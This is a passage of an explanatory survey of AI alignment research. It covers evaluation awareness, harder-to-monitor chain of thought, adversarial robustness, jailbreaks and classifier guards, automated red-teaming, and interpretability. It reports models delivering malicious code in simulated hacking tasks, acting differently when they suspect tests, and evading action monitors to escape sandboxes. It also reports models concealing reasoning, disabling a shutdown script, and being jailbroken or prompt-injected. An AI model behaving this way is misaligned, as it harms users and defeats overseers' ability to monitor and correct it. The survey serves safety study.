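Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, the benchmarks that agents can optimise against in half an hour are poor guides to the failures that matter most. Chen and colleagues share this worry, because some failures may appear only after days of work, and testing for them would require many long runs. Other failures are so new or rare that no benchmark exists for them. Chen and colleagues therefore expect alignment progress to slow relative to capabilities, but not to stop.

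### Better behaved, or better at spotting tests

AISI also checked whether later models had the same problem. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate was 60% for Mythos 5, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

The later Claude models never delivered an attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether they had become better aligned or behaved because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 had considered in only 2% of its runs that the challenge might be a test of its alignment, while the later models raised the possibility far more often. A zero attack rate can also mislead because a model may hold back for practical reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack either, but it mostly cited practical obstacles.

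Evaluation awareness is now very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, whether it was being evaluated. The model did not necessarily reach a firm conclusion or act on one.

Three different things go by the same name, and the numbers for them vary a lot:

- *Ability to tell.* *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the capability to distinguish tests from real use. It cites an earlier benchmark on which the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
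- *Raising the possibility.* This is what the 96% counts, along with the 2% for Mythos 5.
- *Acting on it.* Anthropic looks for this with tools that read a model's internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts showed awareness of a test shaping a real choice, up from 32% for Opus 5.

The last of these most affects whether scores can be trusted. Even then, a model that spots a test might become more careful, or it might decide that nothing is at stake and misbehave more. Mythos 5 seems to have done the latter in July, when it insisted, on poor evidence, that the developer was simulated. For example, it treated a settings file for AI coding tools as a sign that the developer was an AI.

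### How developers reply

Leike thinks test awareness has some effect but played "a pretty minor role" compared with the progress of 2025. His best evidence comes from Opus 4.5. Anthropic found and removed training data that was making the model suspicious of tests, and the finished model was both much less aware of tests and much less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding bad behaviour, one would expect measured misbehaviour to go up.

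That is a good argument, though other parts of the training may have changed between versions. It also concerns a model from November 2025, and Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models. On the July incident, XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' better behaviour. AISI doesn't deny this, but says the evidence isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

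Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. It seems fair of cheema to complain that the company measures how often awareness occurs in Mythos 5.2 without estimating how much it changes behaviour, or even in which direction. The reply is convincing for much of the 2025 improvement but considerably weaker for the drop from 60% to zero.

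Records of ordinary use partly avoid this problem, because real work gives a model less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company caught it getting around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In those cases it was trying to finish the user's task. But this figure includes only the cases the monitors noticed.

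### Reasoning that is harder to read

Monitors rely heavily on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Much of the evidence above does too, including the counts of evaluation awareness. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating in its August study because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat.

Models' written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects the developers' own admissions. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than past models, though still legible. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence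 that it may be harder to monitor.

One cause is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, say some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than AISI expected.

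Monitors can watch a model's actions instead, but models are getting better at evading these monitors too. AISI tested whether models could escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions, using a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. These results are compatible with the fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox test, because Mythos 5.2 appears to be much better at escaping but to try it much less often of its own accord.

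Some of the decline is within developers' control. They can avoid penalising bad thoughts in the written reasoning, which Davies and Bearman warn can teach a model to hide them while its behaviour stays the same. They can also avoid designs that let a model think at length without writing. Both choices may reduce performance, and a company may not want to accept that unless its competitors do too. OpenAI disclosed the problem with GPT-6 Astra, drew a good deal of criticism for it, and released the model anyway.

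## Making models resist hostile inputs

Attackers look for inputs that a model's developers didn't think to test. A model that behaves well until somebody words a request cleverly isn't reliably doing what its developers intend. Researchers have measured progress on this problem for longer than on any of the other six.

Most of the work concerns two kinds of input. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a model fail. For example, a model may label a photo of a horse as a deer after changes too faint for most people to notice. A *jailbreak* is a prompt meant to get a model to do something it would normally refuse.

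Some of the people who know this record best think it is poor. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) quotes Nicholas Carlini, who has spent years breaking published defences, as saying "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Scores on the field's main benchmark suggest that he was exaggerating, but that progress has still been disappointing.

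### The CIFAR-10 record

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The best models classify the unaltered photographs almost perfectly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks more than 120 models by how many test images they still classify correctly after an attack program has altered the images. Under the standard rules, the program can change each colour value in a pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 255. RobustBench tests every model with the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack. A common test matters because many published defences did well in their designers' own tests and then failed against a better attack.

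In 2018, a model by Aleksander Madry and colleagues classified roughly 45% of the altered images correctly. By 2019, a model that also learned from unlabelled images had raised the figure to 59.53%. It reached almost 66% in late 2020 and 71% in 2023. The highest confirmed score is 73.71%, from 2024, though newer entries may have slightly exceeded it. Accuracy therefore rose about 15 points in the first year or so and about 14 over the next five.

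### How adversarial training works

Most of these gains come from *adversarial training*, which means training a model on images that a program has altered to fool it. For each batch of training images, it goes like this:

1. The program makes a small random change to each image.
2. It searches for the permitted change that most increases the model's error, usually in ten small steps.
3. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the model does better on the altered images, while still giving some weight to the originals.
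4. It moves on to the next batch and searches again, because the changes that fooled the old version of the model may not fool the new one.

In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with no entry of δ larger than 8/255

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change to the image, f_θ is the model and L measures its error. The inner maximum is the largest error the attacker can cause by choosing δ, and the developer trains the model to minimize that error. The ten-step search makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation as usual.

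Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 models with conventionally trained models of the same design. Every robust model was less accurate than its counterpart on unaltered images, by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points in the direct comparisons. A company that wants the most accurate product therefore has a reason not to use adversarial training, the best-known defence.

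### Where more compute and data stop helping

Perhaps the problem only needed more resources. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this by training models with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated images. They then fitted a curve to the results. With perfectly realistic training images, it simplifies to

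error = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. E doesn't, so it sets a floor.

The curve showed that the previous record-holder had used too large a model and too few images. With the same amount of compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model less than a third of the size, and it scored about a point higher. With more compute, they reached the 73.71%.

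It also levels off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level with existing methods would take around 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. That is hundreds of millions of times what their best model used. The estimate extrapolates the curve far beyond the data, and a better training method would have a different curve. Still, it is strong evidence against relying on existing methods with more compute.

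To find out what caused the ceiling, three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best model. The people also got many of them wrong, and would have scored about 90% overall, assuming they got the other 7,371 right. No amount of effort could produce a perfect score on this test, because 727 of the images had been altered so much that the original label no longer fitted, and some of these plainly showed a different object.

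Dropping the 727 images raises the model's score to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%. Both go up by about six points, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The bad images explain why nobody can reach 100%, but not why the model does so much worse than people. The comparison slightly favors people, because the attack program designed the images to fool the model, not people.

### Giving a language model more time to think

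Someone attacking a chatbot can type anything, not just make small changes to an input. Adversarial training needs a set of possible attacks to train against, but Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI point out that nobody can list every jailbreak in advance. Developers train against the ones they know and attackers find others, which the team compares to a game of "whack-a-mole". Making models larger hadn't reliably helped either.

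In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reported on a different defence, letting a model reason for longer before it answers. In the simplest test, o1-preview or o1-mini, two of the company's early reasoning models, had to solve a maths problem while ignoring a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42. In another test, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained planted instructions. The researchers didn't train the models against these attacks or tell them what kind to expect. In many of the tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models spent more time reasoning.

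Giving a model more time to reason looks more attractive than adversarial training, because longer reasoning usually improves ordinary answers as well. The defence worked on clearly defined tasks, but it did not reliably help with requests for harmful information, where attackers often found a wording that made it unclear whether an answer would break the rules. For example, a reply about plagiarism might offer general information or a usable guide, and even human graders struggled to agree on which replies broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can use extra time to apply a clear law but not to repair a vague one.

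Later studies added two conditions. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also benefited from longer reasoning, but only while the attacker couldn't see it. When the attacker could, longer reasoning made the models easier to attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for instance through adversarial training. Combining extra reasoning with adversarial training may therefore work better than using either alone, and extra reasoning probably won't be enough to protect a model with weak defences.

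### Classifier guards

Besides relying on the model to refuse, companies use a *classifier guard*, a separate model that reads users' requests and the main model's replies and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. In the October 2024 plans published with its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described guards that update their score as a reply is being written, so they can cut it off partway. The plans also included limits on access, slower and more thorough checks afterwards, and rapid retraining when somebody finds a new jailbreak.

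Early results were encouraging. In a week-long public challenge in February 2025, 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with a guarded version of Claude, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams won prizes, and one of them got through all eight levels with a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that works on many questions. UK AISI says people had spent more than 3,700 hours trying to break the guards, and had completely succeeded only once, before its automated search defeated them.

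Guards can miss things, so Anthropic has since added another check, in which Claude assesses each conversation for signs of misuse immediately after replying (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). On Claude Fable 5, this catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate is 1%, so a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms. The check takes little compute, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to improve as the models do.

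### Automated attacks and bug bounties

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and a *bug bounty* pays outsiders to do it. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an automated red-teaming method by January 2027 that was at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on October 6.

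Anthropic paired eight challenges from bounty programmes held between April and September 2026 with three generations of its guards against misuse related to biological weapons, making 24 combinations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had stayed open for weeks or months.

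In November Anthropic gave more detail about the system, which it calls Anvil. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (智东西, 2026), human testers in one programme had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight challenges and weaker ones for three more.

Bounty hunters aren't the strongest possible attackers. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* puts Anthropic's top reward at $35,000 and says such programmes often pay researchers badly. Anvil also had tools for probing the guards' scores, which outsiders may not get.

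People still found a greater variety of approaches. Anthropic sorted a sample of human and Anvil attempts into 54 strategies. Of these, 30 appeared in both groups, 18 only in the human attempts and six only in Anvil's. Anvil usually carried out the shared strategies better. Replacing the bounty programme with Anvil would produce stronger attacks but would probably leave some kinds untried.

The gap was wider in cybersecurity, where the target model had to complete a simulated hacking task without setting off its safeguards. Outside experts tried 22 combinations of task and model and reported 11 successes, but nine of those relied partly on another model with weaker safeguards or none. Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations, taking from half an hour to three and a half hours each.

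### Whether better attacks lead to better guards

Finding weaknesses faster is progress on this problem only if the guards improve. Anthropic tested this with guards that stop outsiders from extracting a model's hidden reasoning, the condition that Wu and Xiang found so important. On a fixed set of recorded attacks, the share that got past the guards fell roughly eightyfold, from 31.5% to 0.4%. But when Anvil could adapt its attacks to the new guards, it needed only about three times as many requests as before. For Opus 5.5, the number rose from 2,631 to 9,003.

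The adaptive test is more informative than the recorded attacks because real attackers also adapt. Results on the recorded attacks alone would suggest the problem was nearly solved. In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 33.8% to zero for Fable 5.1, but only from 18.6% to 8.1% for Opus 5. Anthropic made other improvements at the same time, so Anvil doesn't account for all of the decline.

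Attackers can automate too. 智东西 reports that Anvil generally gets stronger as the Claude model underneath it does, so each new generation of guards faces better attacks. Anthropic's usual guards can make it harder for outsiders to build something similar. When Anthropic switched them on for Anvil's own model, they blocked up to 97% of sessions, most of them at the first request, so an outsider would need another capable model without such guards.

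### Raising the attacker's cost

A defender has to handle every input because an attacker needs only one that works. If a guard stops 99.9% of attempts and attempts are independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through. Real attempts aren't independent, and attackers learn from their failures, which can improve their odds further. Researchers have also proved that, under some cryptographic assumptions, filtering out every harmful input can be computationally infeasible.

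The defender also has to cover every route to the model. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on traffic from its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A better classifier wouldn't have helped, because the classifiers weren't switched on for that traffic.

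The usual reply is that an imperfect defence can still be worth having. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they hold out against a burglar with tools, and a safe that lasts half an hour is useful if the police arrive in ten minutes. Guards make attacks more expensive. Most of Anthropic's simulated hacking tasks took Anvil 100 to 1,000 messages with the guards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on, and the largest increase in cost was 28-fold. Each additional message also gives a monitor another chance to notice the attacker and the company another chance to close the account.

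This is a good reply where attackers have limited patience or easier alternatives, as many ordinary criminals do. The relevant measure for them is how much effort a successful attack takes, and defensive work has clearly increased it. The reply is less convincing when software does the attacker's work, since even a 28-fold increase may add only a few hours. Universal jailbreaks weaken it further, because one person can find an attack and share it with everyone else, at least until the company retrains its guards. With biological weapons, a well-funded group might need to succeed only once.

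## Explaining what happens inside a model

A classifier guard can block a bad reply without anyone knowing why the model wrote it. Interpretability researchers try to find out why by studying the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes between reading a prompt and writing a reply. Signs of a hidden plan might show up there even if the reply contains none.

The field has split in two. Some researchers try to explain whole networks, and their progress has been slow. Others use partial knowledge of a model's internals for particular tasks, and they have had several clear successes since 2025.

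### The original aim

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the original goal of Anthropic's team as full understanding, which meant breaking a network into components that people can interpret and describing how those components interact to produce behaviour. With a complete account, a developer could check a model for deception directly instead of inferring its honesty from tests.

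In his introduction to a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Robert Wiblin says interpretability research grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

A *neuron* is a single unit inside the network whose activation is one number. Neurons are the obvious components to study first, but many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous one, in an image model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described the Anthropic team's hopes for the field and named superposition as the problem they were trying to solve first.

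### How a sparse autoencoder works

The main tool for undoing superposition was the *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a short list of active *features*. Each feature should ideally stand for one concept. It works like this:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one layer. Each word or piece of a word gives a list of numbers, x.
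2. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero.
3. It then tries to rebuild x from those strengths. Each feature has its own fixed pattern of numbers, and the autoencoder adds up the patterns of the active features in proportion to their strength. Call the result x̂.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following quantity small, averaged over all the text:

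   ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

5. A person or another language model looks at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description of it, such as "question marks".

The first term in step 4 penalises lost information, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers choose λ to set the balance between them.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. Others have built autoencoders for frontier models, and the method did not fail at that scale.

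It was much harder to tell whether the features were any good. Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare them with, so researchers mostly scored autoencoders on how accurately they rebuilt the activations with a given number of active features. Another common score, the average readability of the features, is easy to inflate. Smith and colleagues imagine an autoencoder in which most features represent particular pairs of adjacent words, which are easy to describe, while a few unreadable features carry all the information. Its average readability would be excellent, so they recommend giving more weight to the features that are active most often.

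### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith and colleagues tried the autoencoders on a practical task, detecting whether a user's request has a harmful purpose. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as those that contained a dangerous request but merely asked the model to repeat it in capital letters.

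The simpler method was a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The team scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

No single autoencoder feature could even fit the training prompts. A detector combining about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts when it used the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, so the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

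The team had predicted the opposite. They expected a detector built from a few readable features to be less able to learn accidental patterns, and so to work better on new prompts.

The comparison is a little unfair to the autoencoders. By inspecting their features, the team noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and fixing the data helped the probe as well. One task also can't settle the matter, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts a model uses. But other teams had disappointing results with detection, steering and the removal of dangerous knowledge. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) says the growing number of negative results casts doubt on whether autoencoders recover meaningful features. Smith and colleagues argue that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be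 so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods. The team made autoencoder research a lower priority.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda says autoencoders are "pretty great" when researchers don't know what is going on in a model and need ideas. But simpler tools do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

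### The turn to "pragmatic" interpretability

In December 2025 the same team gave up on complete reverse-engineering as its goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that progress, both the team's and other people's, had been disappointing. The error in rebuilding activations showed no signs of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate (*self-repair*), which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did. Most existing techniques also struggle with large models that reason at length and take many actions, and these models produce the behaviour that now matters most.

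The team also saw new opportunities to study deception and evaluation awareness directly, because models had started to show both. The team now ties each project to a task with a measurable result and tries the simplest methods first.

When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misalignment fell to 0%, largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt saying, roughly, "you're in a test" and on another saying "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. While the model took the alignment tests, they subtracted a multiple of this difference from its activations, and measured misalignment rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this method, despite years of work on them.

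This casts doubt on the near-zero rate that Leike reported for Sonnet 4.5, but it doesn't show that the true rate is 8%. The subtracted direction might have included something related to misbehaviour itself, which Google DeepMind raises as a possibility but thinks unlikely. Several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests, but didn't make it blackmail anyone.

Sometimes the simplest way to explain a model's behaviour is to read its written reasoning rather than study its internals. A Google DeepMind team did this to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They found that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This method will become less dependable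 if written reasoning keeps getting harder to monitor.

### Turning activations into text

A newer set of tools describes activations in ordinary language. Anthropic's version uses two modified copies of the model it is studying. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained it like this:

1. One copy, the verbaliser, learns to turn an activation into a summary of the text that produced it. The other, the reconstructor, learns to go from the summary back to the activation. This gets the descriptions started in readable English.
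2. The verbaliser then describes a large number of new activations.
3. The reconstructor sees only each description and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilding. The reconstructor trains at the same time.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

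A tool that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and one that reconstructed every activation perfectly would score 1. The score reaches about 0.3–0.4 after the first stage of training and 0.6–0.8 after the full training. It rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so extra compute keeps helping, but each equal gain takes several times as much training as the last.

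This score could mislead researchers in the same way as the autoencoder scores, because it doesn't require a description to be true. Testing the tool on a practical task gives better evidence. In one test, an AI auditor had to identify a hidden motive that Anthropic had deliberately given a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the text tool and less than 3% with other interpretability tools. This is a big improvement, though the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

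The tool has also helped with real models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker. This helped Anthropic find some faulty training data.

Other descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never said so. These signs appeared in 16% of cases in a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, 26% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually believed, but one would expect roughly this pattern if the tool were detecting something real.

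Individual descriptions are often wrong. One mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text, and a description of a passage about a royal dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, so Anthropic looks for repeated themes and tries to confirm them by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed one finding by editing a description. Before finishing a couplet, the model seemed to be planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and converted the difference back into activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match.

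The May version also took too much computation to be practical on every part of a long transcript, because it wrote hundreds of words or word pieces for every activation. Tools for narrower jobs can need less computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It needs only one fixed calculation per layer, and it picked up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than earlier versions did.

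### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it too had shifted from seeking full explanations to work likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic is starting to use tools of this kind as the basis for monitors on its models in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

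Two of the leading teams have made much the same decision a year apart. Their agreement is less striking because the teams talk to each other, and Lindsey commented on a draft of the Google DeepMind post. Anthropic also acted partly out of urgency. It needs other ways to monitor its models as their written reasoning becomes less informative, and investigations of incidents such as the July attack often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A team could reasonably drop a slow project for these reasons even if it expected the project to succeed eventually.

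### Infeasible, slow or badly measured

The best-known defence of the original aim is Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao works at OpenAI but was giving his personal view. One commenter replied that full understanding is impossible because a frontier model contains far more detail than any person could hold in their head. Even answering a single question with certainty runs into this problem, because one would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer.

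This seems right about complete understanding, but researchers could learn a great deal without it. Google DeepMind itself thinks networks have some readable structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb. If so, the practical question is how much of that tail matters for safety, which nobody knows.

Other evidence suggests that the work is merely slow. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences about who gave something to whom. Their explanation involved more than two dozen *attention heads*, the parts of the model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas the earlier researchers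 worked on an existing one. Gao guesses that the methods could extend to existing models.

Poor measurement probably explains a good part of the lost time. Google DeepMind says it learned little from its first six months of autoencoder research because it didn't know how to interpret its main score. The error kept falling, but nobody could say how low it had to get or what an autoencoder could do at that point. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly says that without measurable gains on a useful task, it isn't clear whether anyone is understanding models better.

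Gao thinks the ambitious work does have good measures. For example, researchers can use an explanation to predict a component's activations, replace the real activations with the predictions, and check whether the model still performs as well. If it does, the explanation has captured what matters. But every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind. Those tests therefore can't show which techniques are better and do little to guide research, so researchers fall back on weaker ones. Gao adds that a paper that moves to a stricter test looks no more impressive than its predecessors, which discourages people from trying.

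### Whether neurons needed untangling

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that the field spent years on the wrong obstacle. Cammarata argues that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition, some of which he helped produce. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found interpretations for only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Using better tools on a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Many of the jobs that seem unrelated developed from the main one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and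 then "do it yourself".

These percentages are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job. His results on image models are easier to interpret. In the original version of InceptionV1, the image model where much of this research began, almost no neurons in the last layer could be understood. After some standard improvements to the design, with the model's size and training data unchanged, 99–100% could be.

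*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, reports that neurons in language models are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Some outside support comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme that used individual neurons to detect harmful text, steer models and find hidden behaviours. Neurons did about as well as trained methods at steering. They were usually worse at detection than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as the autoencoder features had been in 2025.

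If Cammarata is right, breaking a network into readable components may be much easier than people thought. Someone would still have to describe how the components interact, which takes much more than a list of what each neuron does. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

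### The case for continuing the ambitious work

Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger, a program that lets a programmer watch code run step by step. Without one, programmers add print statements and guess, learning only a little from each guess. Full understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour. AISI, for example, couldn't tell whether the later Claude models were better aligned or merely suspected they were being tested. More behavioural tests of the same kind won't easily show which explanation is right.

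He also argues that understanding lasts longer than a trick that happens to work. Subtracting one direction from Sonnet 4.5's activations was useful, but nobody knows when the method will stop working. If researchers knew why an alignment method worked, they could better predict whether it would work on the next model.

Another argument, from a commenter on Gao's post, is that training a model until a warning signal disappears may only teach it to hide the problem, as penalising bad thoughts in its written reasoning can. Choosing between training methods by their effect on the signal carries the same risk to a lesser degree. A developer who understood the cause of the problem could fix that cause instead.

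*the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects to judging interpretability research by task scores at all. Judged this way, interpretability tools have to compete with methods that need fewer resources and don't examine the model's internals, so research survives by winning that competition, whether or not it explains anything. The essay particularly criticizes activation-to-text tools, which can invent the thoughts they are supposed to detect and don't show which part of an activation led to which claim.

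That is a drawback of the pragmatic approach, but the years spent on autoencoders show what can happen without outside tests. Google DeepMind agrees that some of the field should keep trying to reverse-engineer networks, and says only that the next researcher to join would probably do more good elsewhere, so the disagreement is mostly about what share of researchers should do this work. The ambitious work is still fairly varied. The Alignment Research Center, for example, approaches explanation through mathematical theory.

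The best argument against waiting is that some of the work may have to be done in sequence. Thousands of AI agents could share the work of describing neurons, and Cammarata wants to run experiments on that scale. But Gao's next goal is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, and he expects researchers to learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2. If each model depends on lessons from the one before, researchers who stopped now couldn't make up the lost years later just by adding more agents.

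## Judging work that people cannot check

Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to get better results from AI on hard fuzzy tasks, where people struggle to judge the answers. In January 2026, Jan Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the company hadn't made much progress and he didn't really know why.

Leike's best guess was that the practice tasks were unsuitable. Researchers can measure progress only on tasks with trusted answers, and the fuzzy tasks that have them may not benefit from reasoning. For example, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions the fuzzy task of judging which of two chatbot replies is less offensive. Most people can do this quickly, so a technique for reasoning through hard questions would have little to improve. If he is right, the year's work is weak evidence about whether the problem yields to effort, and researchers also lack good tasks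 for testing their methods.

Two of the main scalable oversight methods are debate between AI systems and splitting a task into smaller parts.

### How debate works

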